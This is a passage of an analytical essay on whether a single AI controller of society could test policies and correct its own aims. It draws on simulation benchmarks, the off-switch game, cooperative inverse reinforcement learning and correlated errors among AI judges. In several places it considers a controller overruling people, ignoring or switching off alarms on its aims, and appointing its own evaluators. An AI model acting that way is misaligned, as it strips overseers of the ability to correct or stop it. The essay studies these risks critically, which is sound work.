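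Models do much worse at predicting individuals. In *SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), models matched a person's actual survey answer only 30 to 40 per cent of the time, using records of 480,000 people in more than 30 countries. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because people with the same background often disagree. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) therefore compared four models with a simple table of the most common answer among real people of each age, sex, education level and so on. On questions about American social attitudes, the models were at best as accurate as the table. On questions about values in 63 countries, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate.

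The models treated people as more typical of their group than they are. Americans' political views explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in their confidence in banks, but in one model's answers they explained up to 67 per cent. Larger models were no better. A controller that relied on them would find deep divisions between groups that mostly agree, and might give regions different laws because of disagreements that existed only in the simulation. Chen and colleagues found that in about half of the American cases, a decision-maker who followed the models would target the wrong group.

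Giving the model more information about each person improves its predictions less than one would expect. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of real Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions, then asked both the people and their twins the same 164 new questions. The average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was 0.20. On an accuracy scale where 1 is perfect and random answers score 0.63, the twins scored 0.748. A model given only basic facts such as age and income scored 0.746, and a model given nothing about the person scored 0.734. The twins' estimate of the average answer was slightly worse than asking ten real people. The twins were more accurate for richer and better-educated participants, so a controller using them would be least accurate about the poor.

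The twins also did better on famous experiments than on new ones. People tend to stay with an option already selected for them, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed this effect strongly in a classic experiment but did not show it in a new one designed to test the same thing. Peng and colleagues suspect that the models had learned the classic result from published accounts. This matters because a controller would use simulations mainly for situations that nobody has studied.

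A simulated society that matches census and survey data can still respond wrongly to a policy, so a controller that checked only against those data could miss such faults. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 participants in a climate experiment that covered 62 countries. Three small and fairly old models reproduced people's answers about as well as two ordinary regressions fitted to human data, with average errors of about 25 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 for the regressions. But the models' estimates of the effects of the experiment's messages were off by 9 points, compared with 4 for the regressions.

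Tuning the simulation for realism could make this worse. When Li and Ji chose the instructions that gave the most realistic answers, one model's error in predicting how the messages changed people's behaviour rose from 8 points to 44. The models also exaggerated how consistently people act on their beliefs. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11 among real people, but between 0.39 and 0.75 among simulated ones, depending on the instructions. A government that trusted the models would spend money persuading people who already believe in climate change.

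### When a new policy changes the old patterns

Robert Lucas explained in 1976 why a model that fits the past perfectly can still fail when policy changes. People behave as they do partly because of the policies they expect, so patterns in past behaviour may not survive a new policy. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*, and inflation is the usual example. Suppose unemployment, in per cent, follows the rule

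unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

In a country where inflation has varied around 2 per cent for decades, everybody expects 2 per cent. When prices rise faster than that, wages lag behind, so labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more. The country's records therefore show half a point less unemployment for every extra point of inflation. A simulator fitted to those records would predict that permanent 6 per cent inflation would cut unemployment from 5 per cent to 3. But workers would soon expect 6 per cent and demand higher wages, and unemployment would return to 5 per cent while inflation stayed at 6.

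Lucas wanted economists to model what people want and what they are able to do, and work out from that how they would respond to each policy. Language models may have an advantage over a curve fitted to old statistics. A simulated union negotiator, told that the government intends 6 per cent inflation, could ask for a larger pay rise, because the model's training text covers the wage disputes of the 1970s. No such text exists for an institution that nobody has lived under, and the twins' failure on the new default experiment is a discouraging sign.

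The arrival of a single controller would be a change of this kind. Nearly all the evidence about human behaviour comes from a world of many governments, where money and sometimes people could leave, and where officials knew that foreigners might do better. It provides little information about how honestly people would report corruption, pay taxes or answer surveys if they had nowhere else to go. The closest examples are closed countries such as North Korea, which publish very little. The controller could collect new data once in power, but it would then be too late to use the simulation to decide whether to end competition between governments.

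A simulator of whole societies would also be hard to check against history. A model that starts with the two Koreas in 1948 and predicts that the South will overtake the North may have learned the answer from history books.

### Information that people create by choosing

Goldstein and Salib raise a different objection to central planning by AI in *Liberalism Forever*, which defends markets and democracy in the far future. They say that prices both aggregate information, by combining what many people know, and elicit it, by getting people to reveal what they could not have put into words. They accept that computers can take over some of the aggregating, but doubt that AI could replace markets in eliciting tacit knowledge, which people reveal by choosing among real goods at real prices. They also describe a stronger view, taken from Hayek's 1968 lecture, that the information may not exist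 until somebody faces a price and makes a choice.

If a planner asks a family in a town without a railway how often they would take the train, the family can only guess. Once the line opens, the daughter takes a job in the city, the parents sell the second car, and the family comes to depend on the train. There may have been no fact about their demand for the planner to find beforehand, because these choices created it. Similarly, a country that introduced a new kind of marriage contract would not know how couples would use it until some had signed, quarrelled and gone to court.

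Very accurate simulation would largely answer the objection about tacit knowledge, since a model could predict people's choices without their having to explain them. It could also answer the stronger view, Hayek's claim that choosing creates information, because that claim gives no reason why the choosing has to happen outside a computer. A simulated family would face the simulated fare, take the simulated job and sell the simulated car. If the simulation reproduced how real families decide, it would create the same information sooner.

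The practical obstacles are more serious. To simulate the family, the controller would need to know their present circumstances, which change constantly, so it would have to watch everybody closely and continuously. People also learn from the physical world. Real farmers can learn by planting a new variety of wheat whether it resists a fungus, but simulated farmers can discover only what somebody has built into their simulated fields. And a good record of predicting the effects of familiar policies would not show that the simulator worked for unfamiliar ones. The controller could test this by predicting the results of many new institutions and then setting them up, but that would use up the regions and decades that the simulation was supposed to save.

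### Whether simulated people would matter

If a simulation reproduced how people decide in enough detail to answer Hayek, it might also reproduce whatever makes people matter morally. Functionalists hold that having a mind depends on how a system works, not what it is made of. On their view, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a grieving widow would contain real grief. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term "mind crime" for the danger that an AI might create vast numbers of conscious simulations to study human psychology, then delete them once they were no longer useful. John Searle, a leading critic of functionalism, argued in 1980 that simulating a mind doesn't create one, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. No experiment has settled the question, and asking the simulated widow would not help much, because an accurate simulation would say it was grieving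 whether or not it felt anything.

Much depends on how much detail accuracy requires. GPT-6 Astra forecast the results of Vivalt's trials without simulating the participants one by one, much as an experienced doctor can predict how patients will react to bad news without sharing their distress. Such forecasts raise far less moral concern, but they rely on past patterns and so are the most exposed to the Lucas critique. Simulating each person's reasoning step by step might work better for untried institutions, but it is also the method most likely to create someone who can be harmed. There may be a level of detail that is enough for prediction and too little for the simulated people to have experiences, but nobody knows what that level is.

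Testing each of 1,000 pension systems on a million simulated people for fifty years would involve 50 billion years of simulated life, about six years for everybody now alive. If there were a 1 per cent chance that the simulated people had experiences, the expected amount of experienced life would be 500 million years, some of it in poverty that the controller had imposed as an experiment.

A simulation could repeat the division of Korea without harming real people. But if the simulated North Koreans could suffer, a decent controller would have to stop the run when the famine began, so it would never see how the experiment ended.

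## Can experiments show that the controller's aims are wrong?

Whether a controller should stop a simulated famine depends on whether simulated suffering matters, and running the simulation again would not answer that. Trials on real people have the same problem, because their results are judged on the assumption that the controller is measuring the right things and giving each the right weight.

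### How a better trial can lead to a worse choice

Split the true value of a policy into two parts:

V = M + H

M is what the controller measures about the policy, and H is everything else about it that matters. A trial estimates M. Adding sites, or choosing them by a fair lottery, makes that estimate more accurate but gives no information about H.

Suppose the controller compares two ways of running schools and scores them by exam results. Policy A scores 10 and has no other effects. Policy B scores 12, because its schools have replaced music, sport and free time with exam practice, which harms the children by 5 on the same scale. B is therefore worth 7. Individual results vary with a standard deviation of 10. The controller tries each policy on n pupils and adopts the one with the higher average, so its chance of choosing B is

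P(B) = Φ(2 / (10 × √(2/n)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. With 25 pupils on each policy, z is 0.71 and the chance is 76 per cent.

| Pupils on each policy | Chance of choosing B | Expected exam score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (coin toss) | 50% | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| 25 | 76% | 11.5 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 92% | 11.8 | 7.2 |
| 400 | 99.8% | 12.0 | 7.0 |

Children would do better if the controller decided by coin toss than if it ran the largest trial, but its own records would show them doing better with the trial.

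This happens only because B's hidden harm is larger than its measured gain. If B harmed the children by 1 instead of 5, it would be worth 11, and the largest trial would lead to the best choice. With many policies, more accurate trials help as long as an extra point of M comes, on average, with less than a point of extra harm.

Most sensible measures probably pass that test for ordinary policies, since schools that teach better also get better exam results. They are less likely to pass it for policies chosen by a large search, because a controller that looks through thousands of policies for the highest exam score will tend to find ones that raise the score at the expense of everything else.

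By also asking pupils how anxious they were, the controller would learn that B made them anxious. Many real policy mistakes come from not knowing about such effects. But a controller that gave anxiety no weight would record the rise accurately and adopt B anyway. Further trials of the two policies would show exactly how much anxiety rises for each extra exam point, but not whether the higher scores justify the added anxiety.

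### Bankruptcy and other slow checks

Firms also pursue incomplete targets, but a firm that does so for long enough goes bankrupt. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern Branwen considers why market economies consist largely of firms that run internally on plans and orders. Managers can learn quickly from internal figures, such as the number of daily users, but those figures may be poor guides to profit. Bankruptcy gives very slow feedback, because a company gets a single yes-or-no answer about billions of decisions. But it is hard to cheat, so over time it limits how far the internal figures can mislead a firm.

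In one of Gwern's examples, a slow check corrects aims as well as methods. The AI company DeepMind trained 30 software agents to play capture-the-flag in the video game Quake. Each agent learned from points it gave itself for events such as taking a flag, and each had its own point values. After each set of matches, a second process replaced losing agents with altered copies of better ones, and the alterations could include the point values. An agent that gave itself too many points for taking flags and too few for helping its team-mates would lose matches, and its replacement might have different values. Learning from wins and losses alone would have been extremely slow, but without the second process, the points could have produced teams of selfish players.

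Gwern's example of an economy without the slow check is the Soviet Union. He quotes the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who argues that firms can plan because making money gives them an objective that is "both unambiguous and blinkered". A whole society has no such objective, and Shalizi thinks nobody knows how to agree on one.

Gwern treats physical pain as another slow check, one that overrides a person's plans when they are damaging the body. People who cannot feel pain because of leprosy or diabetes constantly injure themselves. The surgeon Paul Brand spent years developing gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure and warned the wearer, but patients ignored the warnings. When the researchers added electric shocks, some patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing, and switched it on again. A controller that installed an alarm to warn itself of bad aims could likewise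 ignore the alarm or switch it off.

Bostrom listed invasions, emigration and foreign successes as limits on bad states. All three are slow checks of this kind, and a controller would face none of them. Nature would still limit it. If its farm policy exhausted the soil, food would run out whatever its records showed. But bankruptcy improves an economy because surviving firms take the failed firm's customers, and nobody would be left to take over from a controller that had failed everywhere at once.

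Gwern himself doubts that this kind of selection has much effect on firms or cultures. Evolution needs entities that vary, survive at different rates and copy themselves accurately, but a successful company cannot produce a second company just like itself. Selection rarely acts on large cultures because most last for thousands of years, and their customs change quickly for other reasons in the meantime. He thinks traditional farming worked fairly well because farmers saw the results every harvest, whereas hardly any traditional medicine worked.

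A rough calculation supports him. Suppose half the world's countries have a good policy that cuts their yearly risk of collapse from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. After 50 years, 78 per cent of those countries would still exist, compared with 61 per cent of the others, so the policy's share among survivors would have risen from 50 to only 56 per cent. If 1 per cent of the countries with the policy dropped it each year for unrelated reasons, its share would fall. Selection between states is therefore too weak to explain why some have decent aims, and a controller that ended it would lose less than the comparison with bankruptcy suggests. Gwern still wants to keep the slow check, however weak, as long as the fast methods might be aimed at the wrong thing.

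Vanberg and Kerber raised a harder problem, which is that what survives selection need not be good. Natural selection gave animals pain because those that ignored their wounds tended to die, but it also left many people with chronic pain that does not protect them. Similarly, selection between states corrects aims that weaken a state, such as a ruler's wish to build palaces while the farmers starve, but it does not correct cruel aims that leave the state strong. Slave-holding states lasted for thousands of years, and sugar grown by slaves in the Caribbean made some of their rulers richer, so if people learned that slavery was wrong, they did not learn it by watching slave states collapse.

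### Trying out a way of life

John Stuart Mill thought people could learn which aims are worth pursuing by living in different ways. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that because people make mistakes, society benefits from "different experiments of living". He wanted anyone to be free to try a way of life, as long as they didn't injure others, so that its worth could be "proved practically".

Mill had been the subject of such an experiment himself. His father brought him up on the principles of Jeremy Bentham, who judged everything by the amount of pleasure and pain it produced. At 20, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he was working for came about, and realised that he would not. He fell into a long depression and later found relief in Wordsworth's poetry.

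Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, summarises the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's 1991 reading of this episode. Anderson treats Mill's life as a valid test of an idea of the good. Such an idea passes if it gives people an understanding of themselves they find compelling, and can explain their crisis and help them out of it. Bentham's theory could do neither for Mill.

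Unlike the results of a school trial, Mill's crisis could count as evidence against the standard of success. By his father's standards, the upbringing had worked, because it had produced a learned and tireless reformer. Mill's despair became evidence against those standards because he interpreted it himself. A controller that was sure of its aims might have recorded the same despair as an illness and rated schools partly on how quickly they cured it.

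One life is weak evidence. Mill may have been depressed because he was overworked, or for some other reason unconnected with Bentham. People also get used to bad lives and defend them, so contentment does not prove that an aim is right. Mill's remedy was to let many people try many ways of living. Schliesser describes a 2015 article by Ryan Muldoon that develops this into a collective process, in which groups with different values discover over time both what is good and what is just, through a "permanent competition of perspectives".

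Robert Owen's cotton-mill village at New Lanark, in Scotland, was a very different kind of experiment. In the early nineteenth century Owen housed his workers well, educated them, and kept young children in school instead of putting them to work. The village was highly profitable. Owen claimed that more than 20 years of "multiplied experiments" had proved his principles, though he published no protocols or data. He called his father-in-law's earlier scheme "very partial", which Schliesser takes to mean that it had not controlled all of the villagers' surroundings. Owen concluded that his principles applied to all times and people, and proposed to apply them to all of Britain from the top down.

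New Lanark is good evidence that well-housed and educated workers produce more, but much poorer evidence for Owen's ideas about how people should live, because he taught those ideas to the villagers from early childhood. Their approval could show only that the teaching had worked. The more completely Owen controlled the village, the less he could learn from the villagers' opinions of it, and a controller that ran everybody's schooling would have the same difficulty everywhere. Schliesser suggests that *On Liberty* can be read as an attack on the spirit of this early scheme. Owen later turned to small cooperative communities, most famously New Harmony.

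### Who interprets the result

After abolition, Haiti, Jamaica, the United States and other societies had to work out what free labour would mean. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) treats their attempts as tests of moral principles and argues that such tests are more likely to correct moral biases when everyone affected can help design and interpret them. Freed people disputed the terms of their work, and this shaped what their societies understood by freedom.

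In Jamaica, the planters judged emancipation by the sugar crop, which fell sharply after 1838 as many freed people left the estates to farm for themselves. By that measure emancipation was failing, but for the people who left, working their own land was a large part of what freedom meant. A controller that judged emancipation by sugar output would have reached the same conclusion as the planters, even if it had randomly chosen the plantations where people were freed.

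Anderson (2023) generalises the argument in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*. Calling a moral change "progress" seems circular, because it means judging the old values by the new ones. She proposes judging how the values changed instead. If people changed their norms by learning, whether by reducing their biases or through experiments in living, that is a reason to think the new norms are better.

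Anderson's test depends on some moral agreement, because deciding what counts as a bias already takes moral judgement. A slaveholder might have said that the abolitionists were the biased ones. But the test needs only modest agreement, such as that someone who profits from an arrangement is a poor judge of whether it is fair. People who disagree about slavery can still agree on that. A controller judging its own rule would fail the test.

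A central authority also seems unlikely to have authorised the most radical of these experiments. Haiti's enslaved people freed themselves in a revolt, and Napoleon sent an army in 1801 to retake the colony. The Haitians could continue their experiment only because they defeated the army.

### Learning justice from people who are wrong about it

The political philosopher Gerald Gaus argued in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* that even people who care only about finding the most just society need others who disagree with them. Gaus (2018) restates the argument in a reply to critics. In his example, a society can use a market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote to provide each of four things (public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs), which gives 3⁴ = 81 possible societies. With ten such decisions there would be 59,049.

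Gaus imagines a socialist who scores four of the 81 societies for justice:

| | Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Jobs | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present society | Bureaucracy | Market | Market | Market | 50 |
| Public goods by vote | Vote | Market | Market | Market | 40 |
| Incomes set by officials | Bureaucracy | Market | Bureaucracy | Market | 60 |
| Ideal | Vote | Market | Vote | Vote | 100 |

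Putting public goods to a vote makes the society look more like the ideal, but the socialist expects it to become less just, because the rich would dominate the voting. Letting officials set incomes makes the society more just, but leads towards rule by experts and away from the ideal. The socialist has to choose between making the society more just now and moving it closer to the ideal. Gaus argues that this choice is almost bound to arise when there are many institutions and each one's effects depend on the others.

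A controller faces the same choice. If it tries one change at a time and keeps whatever scores higher, it will let officials set incomes, and may get stuck there if every further single change makes things worse. If it heads straight for the ideal, it has to accept the fall to 40 on the basis of an untested score of 100. Gaus doubts that anyone can score a society so unlike their own. He thought people who got close to it would learn how its institutions worked together, and would almost certainly revise their idea of what was best: "As we approach the ideal, it changes before our eyes." A controller whose aims were fixed at the start would continue towards the original ideal.

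Someone with different values might see that having officials set incomes is a step toward the socialist's own ideal. Gaus thinks people who disagree help one another in this way, though he grants that the formal model behind the idea applies only partly to the search for justice. He also thinks that the more unusual someone's outlook is, the more it might teach others, but the more likely they are to dismiss it as madness. His answer is a chain of people, each willing to listen to the next. An evangelical and a militant atheist may never learn from each other directly, but the evangelical may listen to a Catholic scientist, who talks to a broad-minded secular one, who talks to the atheist.

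For this reason, Gaus opposes dividing society into separate communities of like-minded people. Each community would live by its own idea of justice and lose contact with the people who could show what was wrong with it. If a controller gave every creed its own region in order to learn about justice, the controller would see how each creed works in practice, but residents of different regions would have little chance to change one another's minds.

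Much of this learning does not need rival governments, which is a point in the controller's favour. When Gaus was a boy, a mother could smack her child in a supermarket without anyone remarking on it. The accepted rule forbade too much violence against children, and some people began to read "too much" more and more strictly, until smacking a child in public broke the rule. They did not need a second country to copy. A controller that left people free to argue, mix and disapprove of one another would keep this source of moral change.

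Letting groups try their own rules would not be enough to reform the most basic ones. Gaus points out that students in the 1960s could live by new sexual rules among themselves, but could not do the same with property, because everybody has to share roughly the same rules about who owns what. He thought reforming such rules takes democratic legislation. Under a controller, people could still argue about property, but only the controller could change the law.

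### Goals that can change

Some governments have procedures for revising their goals. *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance* (Sabel and Zeitlin, 2011) describes one such method, experimentalist governance, which is common in the European Union. Central and local bodies, along with outside groups that have a stake in the matter, first agree on broad goals and provisional ways to measure them. Local bodies then pursue the goals in their own way. In return, they must report their results and let their peers compare them with the results of other approaches. Everyone involved then revises the goals, measures and procedures based on what they have learned.

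Sabel and Zeitlin, in *New Architecture of Experimentalist Governance*, give full employment and social inclusion as examples of the EU's broad goals. Suppose the member states agree to pursue full employment and to measure it by the unemployment rate. One country reports a large fall. Its peers investigate and find that it has moved thousands of people onto disability pensions, where they no longer count as unemployed. At the next review, the states switch to measuring the share of adults in work. Somebody may then ask whether a parent who stays at home by choice should count as a failure, which is a question about the goal rather than the measure.

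Sabel and Zeitlin describe a similar process in forestry. The Forest Stewardship Council certifies timber from well-managed forests, and the industry set up rival schemes with weaker standards. Retailers and government buyers publicly compared the Council's scheme with its rivals. The industry schemes raised their standards, and the Council made its certificates cheaper and more practical, although the two sides still differed on important points. This is modest evidence that comparison can change organisations' aims as well as their methods. Sabel and Zeitlin wrote that several of the international arrangements they described were new and that it was unclear how well they would work.

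A controller could copy the whole procedure, and the first three steps would be easy for it. Its regions could set targets with it, choose their own methods and report to one another. But Sabel and Zeitlin describe the method as a response to a world in which no single actor can impose its own solution without taking account of others. The European Commission revises its goals with national governments because it needs them to carry out the policy. A controller needs nobody's agreement, so it would take the last step and revise its goals only if it wanted them corrected.

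### A controller that doubts its own aims

An AI system could look for evidence that its aims are wrong if its designers made it uncertain about what it should try to achieve. Machine-learning researchers have developed versions of this idea, and it is the best reply to the objection that experiments take aims as given.

In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a robot tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing what the person finds rewarding. It starts with a range of possibilities and narrows them down by watching what the person does. The robot uses human behaviour as evidence about its own objective, whereas an ordinary trial would record that behaviour as an outcome.

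The two school policies show how this would work. Suppose the controller thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B carries the hidden harm of 5. B's expected value is then 12 − 0.2 × 5 = 11, which beats A's 10, so the controller tries B in one region. Families begin to leave that region in large numbers. The controller believes that such departures would have an 80 per cent chance of happening if the harm were real and a 10 per cent chance if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the harm is real becomes

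(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 = 0.67

B's expected value falls to 12 − 0.67 × 5, or about 8.7, and the controller switches to A. The controller still has no measure of the harm, but it has inferred from the families' behaviour that its exam scores were missing something.

This works even if the controller starts with only slight doubt. If it gave the harm a one-in-a-thousand chance, four such waves of departures would raise that to 80 per cent, provided each had an independent cause. But a controller that started with a probability of zero would stay at zero, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero, and it would have to attribute every departure to something else.

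A designer can accidentally set the probability of a real harm to zero by leaving it out of what the controller can learn. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an experiment in which a person steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then had to act by itself. The robot started with a list of the features that might matter and had to learn only how much the person liked or disliked each one, as a weight between −1 and 1. If the person had cared about something that was not on the list, the robot would have explained the person's movements by the features it knew. A controller's list would be much longer, but it could still omit harms that its designers didn't recognize, as a sugar planter's list in 1780 would have omitted the slaves' wish to own land.

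The controller also has to guess how people's behaviour relates to what they want, because the same behaviour can come from people pursuing one goal sensibly or a different goal badly. If it believed that families often move for no good reason, and put the chance of mass departures without any harm at 70 per cent instead of 10, the same exodus would raise its estimate of the chance of harm only from 20 per cent to 22.

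The robot learns much more when the person is trying to teach it. In the grid experiment, a person who went to the best spot and stayed there taught the robot less than one who also visited the second-best area to show that it was good too. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a simulated cooking task in which a robot had to work out which recipe a simulated person wanted. When the person chose actions partly to inform the robot, the pair made the right dish about 94 per cent of the time, averaged over robots trained with different assumptions about people. This fell to about 70 per cent when the person just cooked, and to 41 per cent when the person also sometimes made mistakes. People living under a controller would mostly be getting on with their lives, and some would be hiding things from it, so it would be learning under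 conditions closer to the 41 per cent case.

A system that doubts its aims can also have a reason to let people stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. If the robot is unsure what the person wants, and the person is fairly rational, the robot does better on average by letting the person decide, because the person will tend to block harmful actions.

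Suppose a controller has a policy that is worth 10 if it is good and −12 if it is bad. It can impose the policy at once, or first ask people who judge correctly 90 per cent of the time whether a policy is good.

| Controller's confidence that the policy is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking | How often people must be right for asking to be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 4.9 | More than 56% |
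| 80% | 5.6 | 7.0 | More than 77% |
| 95% | 8.9 | 8.5 | More than 94% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 9.0 | Never better |

When the controller is 60 per cent sure, it should ask even people who are right only slightly more than half the time. At 95 per cent, it would rather overrule people who are right 90 per cent of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a matching result in a model where the person first sends the robot a message about their preferences. The robot never disables its off switch if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and uncertainty may not be enough.

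Successful experiments would make a controller more confident, so it would have less reason to consult people as its science improved. This is appropriate if the confidence is justified, since a controller that is right should not defer to people who are wrong. But a controller that had ruled out the harm from the start would grow just as confident, and its calculations would lead it to stop consulting people when they could have corrected it.

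The models also assume that the person knows how good the robot's action would be. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the human knows the action's value and the robot does not. This is reasonable for a robot fetching coffee, but less so for a new kind of school or property law, which people may come to value or hate only after living with it. Mill at 19, for example, would have told a controller that Bentham's reforms were exactly what he wanted.

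Finally, these games contain one person, but a controller would have billions of people who disagree. It would need a rule for combining what they want and for deciding whose behaviour counts as evidence. It could be uncertain about that rule too, but then it would need a further principle for learning the rule from people, and at some level its designers would have to write down an answer. In Jamaica in 1780, a system that learned from everyone its designers thought entitled to a say would have learned what the planters wanted. Parliament in London eventually overruled the planters, because Jamaica's laws depended on it and the planters did not control it.

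## Who inside a single system could judge the results independently?

Jamaica's planters could lobby Parliament, but they could not dismiss it or stop its members from hearing witnesses against them. Under a single AI controller, anyone who judged the experiments would work inside the system they were judging.

An *independent evaluator* judges results without depending on the body it judges for its standards, information, funding or safety from reprisal. With its own standards, it can count children's anxiety even if the ministry it judges counts only exam results. With its own sources of information, it can survey the children instead of waiting for the ministry's figures. It needs separate funding because a ministry that pays for one evaluation can decline to pay for the next. It needs safety from reprisal because evaluators who see a colleague punished for publishing an embarrassing result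 may hold back their own.

An evaluator can meet three of these conditions and still be useless. An auditor who is free to write anything but sees only the ministry's accounts will approve whatever they contain, much as the judge in Fernández Salguero's planning benchmark accepted the planner's own corruption figures.

### When a second judge helps

The usual remedy for an unreliable judge is to add another. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, worked out when this helps. Their judges look at proposed projects, some good and some bad, and make mistakes about both. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both judges approve it. In a polyarchy, either judge can approve it alone, so a project that one turns down gets another chance with the other. If each judge approves a project with probability p, and they err independently, then

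P(both approve) = p²

P(at least one approves) = p(2 − p)

Suppose a judge approves 80 per cent of good policies and 30 per cent of bad ones. The table's last two columns show the net result for 100 proposed policies if each good policy adopted adds 1 and each bad one subtracts 1.

| | Good policies approved | Bad policies approved | Result if 25 of 100 are good | Result if 75 of 100 are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
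| One judge | 80% | 30% | −2.5 | 52.5 |
| Two, both must approve | 64% | 9% | 9.3 | 45.8 |
| Two, either can approve | 96% | 51% | −14.3 | 59.3 |

Requiring two decision-makers to approve every proposal helps when most proposals are bad, but it blocks many good ideas when most are not. A region that needs the controller's permission is in this kind of hierarchy. Rival governments are closer to a polyarchy, because one can adopt a policy that another rejects.

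If the second judge always makes the same mistakes as the first, two judges approve 80 per cent of good policies and 30 per cent of bad ones under either rule, just as one judge would. If they share only some mistakes, part of the benefit of a second judge is lost. When the two judges' decisions on equally good policies have a correlation of r, the chance that both approve is p² + r × p(1 − p), where p is the chance that one judge approves. With r at 0.56, two judges who must agree let through 21 per cent of bad policies, compared with 9 per cent if their decisions were uncorrelated, and the result of 9.3 in the table falls to 2.7.

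It also matters who appoints the judges. Suppose a competent official picks a competent successor 90 per cent of the time, and an incompetent one does so 40 per cent of the time. In the long run, 80 per cent of officials are competent. If two judges each choose their own successor, both judges are incompetent 4 per cent of the time. If the senior judge fills both posts, this happens 8 per cent of the time, although the average official is no worse. Sah and Stiglitz found that this pattern holds generally, and concluded that a society that dislikes risk would prefer separate appointments if average output were the same. A controller that appoints its own evaluators is like the senior judge, so its evaluators are most likely to be bad when the controller itself is bad.

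A controller could reply that it can set up two separate judges whenever it likes, whereas separate governments cannot so easily create a common one. Sah and Stiglitz called this argument misleading at best, because whoever has the right to intervene also has a duty to do so when things seem to be going wrong, and must collect information for that purpose. They wrote that the two arrangements are equivalent only if there are "hard and fast commitments not to intervene".

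### Judges that make the same mistakes

An AI controller would probably use other AI systems as judges, since they could read the records of thousands of trials. Researchers already use language models to grade other models' work, and have begun to measure how often the graders are wrong about the same answers.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even if different companies had built them.

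Shared errors distorted how the models graded one another. A model used as a judge overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it shared with them, and it overrated models from its own company especially. It also underrated better models, because it marked their right answers as wrong when it had got the question wrong itself. A controller far more capable than its evaluators would therefore receive some unfair criticism, which would give it a plausible reason to start ignoring them.

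Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how many independent judges a panel of AI judges is worth. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The main panel had ten judges, made from five freely available models with two sets of instructions each. Each judge picked the better of two answers to a question. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three of the leading models of mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5, were much more accurate, at 91 to 93 per cent. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or 1.4 judges. The three companies compete with one another, but their models made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent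 judges would.

Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. More independence did not always mean better decisions. On the main set of questions, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for a majority vote of the three leading models. On a second set, about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3 per cent against 68 per cent.

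Using a different type of AI judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of AI judge and found that both erred in the same places. The data were not enough to determine why, but shared training and a habit of reading the scoring rules too literally were both possible explanations.

AI judges also tend to prefer answers like their own. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that every model it tested, all of which could handle both images and text, favoured its own answers, and found signs that models built on the same base favoured one another. But on one benchmark described in *UDA* (2025), judges ranged from overrating their own answers by 90 per cent to underrating them by 38 per cent.

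All these tests use exam questions and short written answers, so they are a rough guide to how AI systems would judge a pension trial. But they suggest that a controller could not get an independent opinion by asking a copy of itself, and that even a rival company's system might be less independent than it seems. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking AI judges against a small set of trusted examples, which reveals the mistakes the judges share. For a pension trial, those examples would have to come from a source other than the judges or the controller.

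### A government that has to pass its own test

The United States has tried to make its government judge its own trials under binding rules. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 set up the Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation inside the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The centre tests new ways of paying doctors and hospitals, and receives $10 billion each decade.

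Under the law, published by the Social Security Administration as *Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation*, the health secretary may extend a pilot to the whole country only if it is likely to cut spending without harming care, or to improve care without raising spending. The secretary must change or end a pilot that is not expected to meet this test. Before a pilot is extended, the chief actuary of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, a career official who estimates what the programmes will cost, must certify that it meets the spending condition. The innovation centre must also evaluate every pilot, publish the results and report to Congress at least every two years.

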